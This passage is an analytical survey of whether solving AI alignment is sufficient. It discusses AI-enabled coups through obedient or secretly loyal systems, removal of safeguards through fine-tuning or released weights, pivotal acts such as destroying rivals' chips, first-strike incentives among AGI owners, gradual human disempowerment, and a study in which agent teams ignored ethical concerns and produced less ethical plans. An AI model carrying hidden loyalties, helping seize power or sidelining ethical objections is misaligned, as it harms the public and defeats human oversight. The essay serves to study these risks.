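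Another participant in the 2023 discussion did not want to rely on anyone's character and preferred to have a small team run a corrigible AI under an oversight committee that reported to a wider public. The hopeful participant asked why a handful of officials would be any better than one technology executive. The other replied that the difference lay in the rules and the reporting, which would also make it harder for an employee to take over the AI before colleagues noticed.

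A rough calculation supports the case for oversight. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse the power to command an aligned AI. If 50 employees could each give the AI any order they liked, the chance that at least one of them would abuse it would be about 40 per cent. If every order needed the approval of two people chosen independently, the chance that both would abuse it would be one in 10,000. In practice the two might have the same boss or share the same ambitions, so the real risk would be higher.

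The Onus essay suggests a larger version, in which the major powers each hold part of a secret key and the AGI works only on tasks that all of them approve. They would probably approve cancer research and reject most military uses. This would reduce the need to trust any one person, but it would itself be a form of governance. A company could set up its own oversight committee without help from any state, but it could usually abolish that committee too.

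Operators with good intentions and sound procedures might still ask for the wrong thing. One forum writer, in an essay the writer no longer endorses, described a bargain that most of today's leaders would probably accept. Humanity would get ten billion years of life on Earth, with almost everyone better off than anyone has ever been, but could never use resources from outside the solar system. Wiser versions of the same leaders might consider this a catastrophe, because it gives up nearly everything the universe could support.

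This objection matters only by a very high standard. The bargain would primarily benefit humans, so it would easily meet Roko's test. The operators could also delay a final choice by preventing immediate disasters and then using the AI to help people think for as long as they liked. The main danger is that the operators would see no need to wait and would permanently lock in their present preferences.

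### Seizing power with obedient machines

People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running. If enough soldiers and officials refuse, the attempt fails. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Once machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a leader who commands the machines no longer needs the consent of the people they replace. The leader would not have to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces did not intervene.

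They describe three ways this could happen. In the simplest, a head of state or company boss openly has AI systems built to obey them personally. In an emergency, for example, a president might commission military robots that obey only the president, and later use them against a court or parliament.

A secret loyalty would be harder to stop. Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Years later, a government might buy the successors for its army without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

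The third way is for a few people to have exclusive use of the most capable systems. A company's leaders might put millions of copies of an unreleased model to work on hacking, weapons design or political strategy, while everyone else had only weaker models and might not know the stronger one existed.

All three methods work better if alignment is solved. A general would be foolish to attempt a coup with robots that might ignore orders, and a secret loyalty is of little use if later training removes it. A complete technical solution lets builders give an AI an aim and rely on it, but doesn't necessarily let anyone else find out what that aim is.

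The same technology could also prevent coups, because developers could design AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, along with testing independently for hidden loyalties and giving more than one group access to the best systems. A state whose courts, parliament and army all had capable AI would be much harder to overthrow than one where only the president had it.

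But the people most able to take these precautions are often the ones the precautions are meant to restrain. An honest company might adopt them voluntarily, but an ambitious one would have to be forced to, and outsiders would need the right to check. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons, which would replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, or mass surveillance, which would help a new regime find its opponents. The US government punished the company for refusing.

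### How alignment techniques could help people misuse AI

A coup is one way people could misuse an aligned AGI. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the two philosophers who argued against racing to build AGI, warn that an AGI with the wrong aims might take over, while one with the intended aims could give its controllers the power to do the same.

The argument starts with the group whose goals the AI serves, called A. If the AI gives no weight to anyone outside A, its users can pursue their own interests at other people's expense without limit. But A could in principle include everyone whose interests matter morally. Better alignment therefore doesn't necessarily make misuse more likely. Whether it does in practice depends on the methods developers use and who has access to those methods.

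It also matters whether the AI keeps up with changes in what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment "static" if the system's goals match its controllers' current goals, and "dynamic" if they continue to match as the controllers' goals change. Static alignment can turn into misalignment when the controllers change their minds. Dynamic alignment avoids this, but it makes it easier for controllers to carry out long and elaborate schemes, because the system keeps following them whatever they come to want.

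They then look at several actual techniques:

| Technique | What it does | How it could affect misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Developers reward answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Anyone able to retrain the model can reward harmful answers |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | Anyone with access to the model's internals can make it less honest instead |
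| Corrigibility | The system accepts new aims from the people in charge | Whoever takes charge can give it harmful aims |
| Robustness | The system behaves consistently even when someone tries to trick it | It blocks many tricks, but if the aims are bad they are harder to change |

How easily someone can defeat a model's safeguards depends heavily on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try to use prompts to get around its safeguards, but only people with access to its internals can use representation engineering. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, everyone gets full access, and a small amount of further training can remove the safeguards.

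Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a machine that does not reliably follow it. They still favour research on robustness, on AI with limited goals, and on alignment with a wide enough group. They also prefer policies that reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and establishing clear legal liability for harm.

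Their examples come from imperfect techniques. With a complete technical solution, builders could give an AI exactly the aims they chose. They could make it refuse to help users build a biological weapon, and no message would get around the refusal. That would mostly prevent misuse by outsiders, as long as the builders wanted to prevent it. It would not stop misuse by the builders or by whoever gives them orders, and once the method became known, other builders could use it to create AI with harmful aims.

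### Preventing dangerous rivals

The third step of the argument depends on what people who worry about AI risk call a pivotal act. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people use the term for something that decisively improves humanity's chances, such as preventing every hostile superintelligence. The entry compares the future to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Raising the share of red cards among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would not.

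Most great achievements fail this test. Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as non-pivotal, since neither would solve the alignment problem. An AI that copied 50 human researchers into computers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed might qualify, because each could do about 190 years of work on alignment in a week. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

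*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes how loosely many people have used the term since about 2020, after picking it up from context. In arguments about alignment, the term often refers only to the first team to build a safe AGI using it to shut down everyone else's projects, by force if necessary.

Preventing every other AGI would take considerable power. Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do it, and gives burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, as an example of what would work. But a complete technical solution would make the powerful AI safe for its owners to use, so the harder question is whether a good AI would agree to stop every other AGI.

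The participant who helped set out the argument in 2023 had doubts about this. Some political aims may be impossible to achieve ethically, however capable the agent is. Suppose a government refuses to close its AGI project. A scrupulous superintelligence could offer a generous deal and explain the danger better than any human. If the government still refused, the AI would have to use force or let the project continue.

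An AI with moral qualms about burning the chips might still decide that force was justified, as most people think it is in self-defence. Police use force, but they usually act under laws and answer to courts. An AI working for one company would have no such authority unless governments granted it, and the argument assumes that governments are not very competent. An obedient AI could burn the chips without qualms, but the outcome would then depend on the judgement of whoever gave the order.

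In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) worries about what happens before anyone has the power to act. If a laboratory intends to destroy its rivals' chips one day, those rivals will fear it and rush to build AGI first. The laboratory will also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders, and one of them might use the AGI against it.

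Critch would rather have many states and companies share the work. They might improve computer security across the internet and install devices in each country that could disable rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Yudkowsky asked who would run this "global dictatorship", how it would watch every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening any effective plan would be.

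Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work does not make it voluntary. But a country has less reason to launch a desperate attack on a programme it helped design, and the members can restrain one another if someone tries to misuse it. Critch's version still depends on states cooperating over monitoring and enforcement, which is much of what a halt would require.

If alignment were solved, keeping rivals from becoming dangerous might not require shutting them all down. Owners have no use for an AI that ignores them, so most developers would gladly adopt an alignment method that was cheap and worked on every system. *Alignment is not enough* warns that the method may work only up to some level of ability, in which case a company chasing profits could push its models past that level. Even if everyone used a perfect method, many powerful AIs would still be obeying people who distrust one another.

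### Many obedient AGIs in rival hands

A widely discussed scenario on LessWrong describes how AI could lead to disaster even if alignment is solved. The first AGIs follow orders, partly because obedience is easier to build than good values and lets people correct mistakes, and partly because the people in charge like power. AI improves gradually enough that the first AGI has no weapon that would easily defeat its rivals. To stop them, it would have to sabotage their computers and then monitor the world for new projects. Its owners may not dare to try this, because it might fail or provoke a nuclear war.

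More and more groups therefore acquire an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually one owner tells its AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, become far more capable, and strike before anyone else does. If the first to attack wins, even owners who would prefer peace have a reason to attack.

The risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. If each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of a decade without an attack would be about 60 per cent with five owners but less than 1 per cent with 50.

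Fear could also push a peaceful owner to attack. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each of two powers, winning a war is worth 8 because of the damage, and losing is worth nothing. A first strike succeeds with probability s, and the attacker loses everything if it fails. If one power thinks there is a chance r that the other will strike first and destroy it, waiting is worth 10(1 − r) and striking is worth 8s. Striking is the better choice when

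r > 1 − 0.8s.

If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, a power that thinks its rival is at least 28 per cent likely to destroy it should strike first, even though both would prefer peace. If a strike has only a 50 per cent chance of success, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. Better defences and better grounds for trust therefore make war less likely.

One commenter saw a contradiction in the scenario. Winning means preventing all rivals, which is a pivotal act, so if the first attacker can win, the first AGI could have carried out a pivotal act too. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't win either. The reply was that a pivotal act can be possible but difficult and bloody, so careful owners keep putting it off until a ruthless one goes ahead. This works only if attacking becomes easier over time or ruthless owners will accept damage that careful ones won't. Both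 are plausible.

Other commenters doubted that attackers would have such an advantage. Biological weapons may favour whoever strikes first, but many other technologies do not. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war, and an aggressor in a world of many AGIs would face everyone else. But nuclear deterrence works partly because each side expects the other to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, and the owner in the scenario hides to prevent retaliation.

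A more hopeful reply is that every side would have superhuman advice. An obedient AI that foresaw disaster should warn its owner before carrying out an order, and an AI built without such warnings would be a bad product. If all the AIs could see that a fight would ruin everyone and that a fair deal was available, their owners should choose the deal.

Good advice would help leaders who had misunderstood their situation. But in the example above, both powers already know that peace is better, and the danger comes from each side's fear of the other. AI could reduce that fear by designing inspections that reveal a hidden attack without exposing other secrets. However, an obedient AI negotiates for one side, so it could also help its owner cheat. Leaders who would rather risk everything than share power might ignore even perfect advice.

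Another suggestion was that several groups form an alliance and instruct their AIs to serve everyone's interests. If the alliance had most of the chips and kept improving quickly, outsiders would find it hard to catch up and would do better to join. But its members would first have to trust one another enough to forgo using their own AGIs for national advantage, and the early leaders would have the most to give up.

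Even so, the scenario's author was not convinced that the problem had a solution, and thought a handful of AGIs under a few governments might coexist for a time, but probably not indefinitely. The author's remaining hope was that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would be frightened enough to cooperate. They would ban new AGI projects, share the benefits widely so that other governments accepted the ban, and use the AGIs they had to enforce it with as little force as possible. Obedient AI would make such a ban much easier to enforce, but rival governments would still have to agree to it when they trusted one another least, perhaps within the few months before another developer caught up.

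## How people could lose out even if every AI does as it is told

Obedient AI could leave most people worse off even if nobody starts a war or stages a coup. In his 2023 essay, Roko compared controllable superintelligences to an invasive species that would outcompete humans in business, politics and war. He thought that if they arrived in a world with as much conflict as today's, that world might end up without humans by default.

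Grey squirrels are a good example of what he had in mind. People brought them to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century, and they have since replaced the native red squirrel in most of England. They did this mostly by getting more out of the same food and by carrying a virus that kills red squirrels, and they rarely attack them.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that squirrels compete for themselves and their young, while an obedient AI works for whoever gives it orders. The commenter who answered Roko made roughly this objection, trusting researchers not to build an invader. Roko's claim therefore needs an explanation of how machines could displace people while only doing what people ask.

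### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer such an explanation. Krueger is one of the authors. They use "alignment" for economies and governments as well as for AI, and mean by it how far a system satisfies what humans want, individually or together. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
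2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so damage in one can spread.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps to feed themselves.

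None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone or to want power. The most important claim is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. This is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people. For example, a mayor listens to the city's bus drivers because they could strike, even if they never do. Once the buses drive themselves, the drivers can still vote but lose that leverage, although no law has changed and every bus goes where the city sends it.

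### Work and wages

According to Kulveit and colleagues, for over a century about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of output. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a stranger with coffee because the stranger can pay, and most people can pay because they work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into jobs that machines could not do. An AGI could do most of the new jobs as well, so people might no longer be able to earn a share of what the economy produces.

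Competition would push employers toward AI even if they disliked the result. Suppose two equally large firms both use obedient AI, but one has a manager check every important decision. If the checks hold its growth to 3 per cent a year while its rival grows by 8 per cent, the careful firm's share of their combined business falls from half to about a fifth in 30 years. Governments add to the pressure by taxing and regulating employment much more heavily than software. Students also have less reason to train for work that a machine may soon do, and employers have less reason to train them.

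People may face competition from heavy users of AI before they face it from AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers a scenario in which teams of humans and AI outcompete people working without AI, even though relying on AI has distorted the team members' values. Over time, important work would reflect human values less, even though people would still be doing some of it.

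In a milder version of this future, people grow richer through investments or state payments but have less say over the economy. In the worst version, automated businesses outbid them for land and energy, and the prices of necessities rise faster than people's incomes.

The early evidence from labour markets is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total employee numbers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little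 evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

Jobs for beginners would become scarce if employers stopped training people for work they planned to automate. But these studies are weak evidence about whether firms and governments can do without people altogether. A lasting fall in labour's share of output would be more direct evidence that they can.

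A healthy labour market would not be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before it can do every task. Rising wages would therefore fit their theory, but so would falling wages, so neither would give it much support. For now, the economic part of the argument depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

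### Ideas and companionship

Kulveit and colleagues think of customs and beliefs as competing to spread, somewhat as species do. Until now these have needed human followers, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. AI weakens this limit because AI systems can write arguments and songs, pass them on, and increasingly be their audience. A belief that made its human followers miserable or discouraged them from having children could keep spreading.

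They give the early and fairly harmless example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 began to show a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now start talking like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, even though nobody set out to preserve that personality.

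Products that do exactly what their customers want could cause much of the harm. A lonely person, for example, can order an AI companion with endless patience. If millions of people do this, they may spend less time with one another and get less practice at settling disagreements, even though none of them asked for that.

People might still make more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. Whether that would be a serious loss depends on what the more powerful machine-made culture encouraged people to do.

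### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. That need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue. A ruler who can pay the army and reward powerful families without taxing the public has less reason to listen to it.

Suppose AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. Educating a child costs the state $200,000 and used to bring in $600,000 of tax over a working life, but now brings in only $50,000. These figures are invented, but any large enough fall would have the same effect. The finance minister asks an obedient AI how to balance the budget, and it correctly reports that schools have become a bad investment. The minister is fond of schools, so he or she cuts their funding only slightly.

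A neighbouring country then cuts its own schools further, uses the savings to lower taxes on AI companies, and attracts two of the largest. The next minister feels obliged to match the offer. Teachers go on strike, but this costs the treasury very little. Voters complain too, but the government cannot risk losing the companies, which can also afford better lobbyists. Forty years later, all the AI systems have followed their instructions and the country still holds elections, but every party with a chance of winning promises to keep the companies happy.

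Automated police and soldiers would make coups easier and leave the government with less to fear from protests. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

None of this is inevitable. Norway was already an established democracy when it discovered a large oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. The oil states therefore show that this can happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how likely it is.

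### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on institutions to correct one another. If wages disappeared, for instance, voters could tell the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but they argue that this would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People who used to fund the government would then live on its payments, so their welfare would depend on rulers who needed them less than before.

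Those with influence over one part of society can also use it to gain harmful influence over another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway politicians and make smoking attractive. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could fund similar campaigns, win looser rules, and then have even more to spend on campaigning. If the public asked the government to protect it from manipulative AI, officials would gain more control over what people read and say, and they might use that control to protect themselves.

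These examples show that damage can spread between institutions. It is harder to say whether it usually would, because the same connections also let a healthy institution help a failing one.

### Why good behaviour may not add up

Großmann says that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group, and that a well-behaved group may still do harm once it becomes part of a society. His example is a program that assigns police patrols. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, and the program learns from those records and sends even more patrols to the same streets. This cycle can keep escalating even if officers accurately record all the crime they see.

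People can also lose out when AI systems give ordinary help to many users at once. An AI system that drafts an objection to a building project helps its user. But if every resident uses such a system, the planning office may get more objections than its staff can read, and then no objection has much influence. The effort of writing letters used to keep the number manageable, though nobody had planned it that way.

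In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over from one AI agent to a team. They gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the jobs were consulting projects based on real cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, a goal a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another before one of them wrote a proposal. A language model then scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the principles Anthropic had published for Claude.

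The other two jobs were programming tasks. One was to build a news recommendation system, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused more jobs, which earned them perfect ethics scores. The gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. When the job was to sell more painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals found the same pattern.

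Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the trouble. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, completed it without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the programming teams, one agent had designed a more balanced system but approved a colleague's plan that would have promoted as much misinformation as possible.

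A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on most of the jobs. The table shows how far teams fell short of single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Job | Shortfall with Opus 4.1 | Shortfall with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model recommended less misinformation, but single agents and teams improved equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for teamwork.

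Großmann points out that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the study does not show perfectly aligned agents failing as a group. The results with Opus 4.5 suggest that better models can remove much of the problem, though not reliably.

How aligned the teams were also depends on whose wishes count. They gave clients more of what they had asked for, but departed further from what Anthropic wanted. They might count as better aligned if alignment only means obeying the customer. All the agents in a team also served the same client, whereas in a real economy many would work for rivals.

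### Companies that trade only with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes how competition could lead to disaster without any single culprit. He focuses on processes, such as wars and economies, that continue in much the same way whichever agents carry them out. If one company leaves a profitable market, another usually takes its place, so persuading a single company to behave better may change very little.

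One of his scenarios, which he later set out with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a "production web". Companies automate their management to make decisions faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because dealing with humans slows them down. Eventually automated mines supply automated factories, which build machines for the mines, and the whole network can operate without human workers or customers. Its companies then have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and may use up resources or cause pollution that people cannot survive.

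In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to human extinction, on top of other dangers from AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate but do not offer their own.

A commenter on Critch's scenario asked at what point an aligned company would start to harm its owners. The commenter argued that it could be just as automated as its competitors, trade with the same partners, earn the same profits and use them as its shareholders wished. Critch replied that companies would adopt AI once it was reliable enough to give their owners an advantage over competitors, which is a lower standard than being safe for everyone to use at once. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and said that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment.

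His reply works best for harms that a company can pass on to others. An AI running a factory might serve the shareholders perfectly while the factory's smoke drifts over the next town. But if a million factories made the air unbreathable, the shareholders would have to breathe it too, so they would have a strong reason to want it stopped.

### Why people might let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the forum, argues in detail that it would seem odd for people to do nothing if they could see the harm coming and their machines obeyed them. In its view, the convincing versions of the danger either involve AI that is not really aligned or end with a few humans in control.

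The author accepts that people will lose their wages, but argues that some will still own companies, land and shares. Aligned AI can invest for them, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. As long as humans have most of the money, they will decide which films, ideas and companions succeed. Others will see that people harmed by AI products are doing badly, and will avoid copying them.

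The author finds it especially hard to see how the most powerful people could lose out. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and they would have superhuman advisers to warn them. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes it easier to cooperate.

A slow decline would give everyone more time to respond than a sudden takeover. Letting a trustworthy AI make decisions might also be an improvement, because people are often selfish or incompetent. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite a technical solution is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

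Kulveit replied in the comments that it depends on whom the AI is aligned to. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge might gradually become figureheads. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over how they spend the money. Another commenter objected that the history of British kings losing power looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a quiet decline. Charles I was executed, and rebels drove out James II. The author also wondered why leaders who saw this coming would not change the AI's goals.

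Kulveit argued that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A colleague who continued the discussion for him added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This is a good reason to think people would become more vulnerable, but it does not explain why the state would turn against them. He also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies at the time. This restriction would mostly favour rich humans over poor ones, rather than AI systems over humans, because the same rules limited what AI systems could own.

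Even honest advice may not be enough when many people have to act together. Suppose each of 100 firms can gain 5 by letting AI run it without supervision, but each time a firm does so, each of the 100 loses 0.1. An honest AI would have to tell each firm's owner that dropping supervision brings a net gain of 4.9, whatever the others do. If all 100 owners do it, each ends up 5 worse off. The AI can also explain this and recommend an agreement to keep supervision, but it cannot make the other 99 firms sign.

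A government could easily solve the problem by regulating all 100 firms. According to the notes, governments can be expected to do that, and to tax and redistribute AI income too. It is reasonable to expect both of a competent state, but the case against gradual disempowerment then depends partly on good governance. It does not show that a technical solution would be enough in a badly governed world, unless the few people in charge can settle matters among themselves. If they do, they may look after themselves and leave out everybody else.

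People may also prefer not to hear the warnings. The author tried to make the best case that people could be disempowered even with alignment solved, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, companies could make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and then come to believe what it tells them. The author still thought this outcome unlikely, because AI has to be accurate about things customers can check, and that honesty might well carry over to other subjects.

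Another forum participant suggested that an AI that only satisfies people's preferences cannot make them wiser. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, an obedient AI will not challenge it, even if the belief eventually ruins them. An AI designed to correct the person's judgement might do better, but its designers would then decide which of the person's wishes count. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. An AI that pursued people's considered wishes, as in CEV, would have a reason to prevent the decline, while one that followed their day-to-day orders might help cause it.

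Some people might accept the loss. One of the paper's other authors imagined a leader choosing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting an AI take over. If enough leaders made that choice, the rest would find it hard to compete without doing the same.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to conflict and to people's ability to change course. He says their theory includes how one loss causes another but leaves out the reactions that would slow the process. Workers, voters and officials will act on what they expect AI to do to them, perhaps long before it happens.

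A simple model shows why this matters. Let y be the influence people have lost so far, in points out of 100. Each year, new uses of AI take away another p points, existing losses cause further losses equal to a fraction f of y, and people win back a fraction r of y. The loss a year later is then

y + p + (f − r) × y.

If p is 1 point, f is 5 per cent and r is 10 per cent, the loss levels off at 20 points. If f is instead 10 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the loss reaches 100 points in about 37 years. With p at 1 point, the loss levels off below 100 points only if r exceeds f by more than 1 percentage point. Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that p and f could be greater than zero, but their conclusion also requires r to be too low to keep the loss below 100 points, and they have less evidence for that.

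They do have reason to expect r to fall over time, because what people would be losing includes the strikes, votes and purchases they would use to win back influence. An early reaction would therefore be much more valuable than a late one, but it might not be peaceful. Jedlička expects that the worst disruption may come from social conflict over AI that people believe is coming.

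## What a stable order that mainly benefits humans would require

People could lose most of their influence even if every AI followed its instructions, so a description of success has to cover society as well as AI systems. In 2023, Roko described success as a stable equilibrium in which humans are still the primary beneficiaries of civilisation. Stability and human benefit are separate requirements, because an equilibrium can be unstable and even a stable one can do people little good.

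### Equilibrium, stability and benefit

Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, because no driver would gain by driving on the right. Bribery can be an equilibrium too, since an honest applicant in a corrupt country just waits longer for a permit.

The rule of driving on the left is also stable, because it recovers within minutes when a few tourists get it wrong. A fishing quota that fishermen respect only because everyone else does is less stable, since one season of cheating could end it for good. No society recovers from everything, so anyone who calls one stable should say which shocks it could survive. After AGI, a stable society would have to survive wars, economic crises, changes of leadership and new generations of AI.

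Primary beneficiaries need not be in charge. A baby is the primary beneficiary of a nursery and controls almost nothing in it.

Suppose a good ruler governs a country entirely for its citizens, and nobody would gain by rebelling. The citizens are the primary beneficiaries and the arrangement is an equilibrium, but the ruler has no plan for a successor. Say a good ruler has a 90 per cent chance of handing over to another good one, and nobody can restore good government once a bad ruler takes over. The chance that the country is still well governed after ten successions is then about 35 per cent. If citizens could remove bad rulers, so that a good ruler followed a bad one 80 per cent of the time, the country would have a good ruler about 89 per cent of the time in the long run. A country run by an AI would also go through successions, because somebody would update the AI and eventually replace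 it.

In one possible order, AI systems run everything and people live as dependants, with good homes and medicine but no vote. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped organise a 2025 workshop on what might follow AGI. According to his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the researcher Richard Ngo argued there that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, so people should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between parent and child.

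Children depend on their parents, but most parents love their children, and the children grow up. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives less comforting examples of unequal partners. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which help to power most complex cells, after it acquired a substitute for their function. Dependants can be the main beneficiaries of an arrangement only while something keeps the more powerful party kind to them. People who value self-government for its own sake would add that even very comfortable dependants lack part of what is good for them.

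Critch and Krueger wanted people to have more security than kindness provides, so in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) they called for research on "human-compatible equilibria", in which people have economic and social roles that nobody has much incentive to give to an AI system. But an AGI can by definition do nearly all intellectual work, so there may not be many such roles.

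### Richer people in a much bigger economy

A third case is harder to judge. Suppose that people receive 60 per cent of all income when AGI arrives. The whole economy then grows by 30 per cent a year, while people's income grows by 3 per cent. After 20 years,

- people's income is 1.03^20, or about 1.81, times what it was, a rise of 81 per cent;
- the economy is 1.30^20, or about 190, times its original size;
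- people's share of all income is 60 × 1.81/190, or about 0.6 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people are richer than ever but nearly all economic activity serves AI operations. Whether people are still the primary beneficiaries depends on what the other 99.4 per cent is for. If it pays for power stations and laboratories that people have chosen to build for later use, they are saving most of their income, and the economy still chiefly serves them. If it pays for calculations that matter only to machines, people are minor beneficiaries, even though they live well. It could also belong to a few hundred human owners, in which case the primary beneficiaries are human but don't include most people.

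We can tell whose interests come first by looking at what happens when they conflict. In a cold winter, for example, the grid might not be able to supply both homes and data centres. People come first if the law reliably keeps their homes warm, even if they receive only 0.6 per cent of the income, but not if data centres can outbid them for power. Such conflicts would be common if machines and people needed the same scarce things. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy grew, someone whose income had risen by 81 per cent could buy less than a hundredth as much land as before.

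Mohseni uses a lower standard, which is whether people are better off than before AI. By that standard the 81 per cent rise is a success, as long as land and other necessities stay affordable. Mohseni says hopeful people usually have this standard in mind, but does not say it is the right one.

Someone might also object that machines could be beneficiaries worth caring about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures total welfare as the value of human consumption plus λ times the value of what goes to AI successors, where λ is between 0 and 1. The economy in the example wastes nearly everything it produces if λ is 0, but may be a great success if λ is 1. Roko's standard doesn't require λ to be 0, since primary beneficiaries need not be the only ones. But it requires people in general to live well, and institutions to put people's interests first when they conflict with those of machines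 or of a few owners.

### Casper's four conditions

Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, asks what would have to be true of whoever controls transformative AI for the danger from it to end. He calls this group the "TAI regime", and it could consist of people, AI systems or both. It would have to be:

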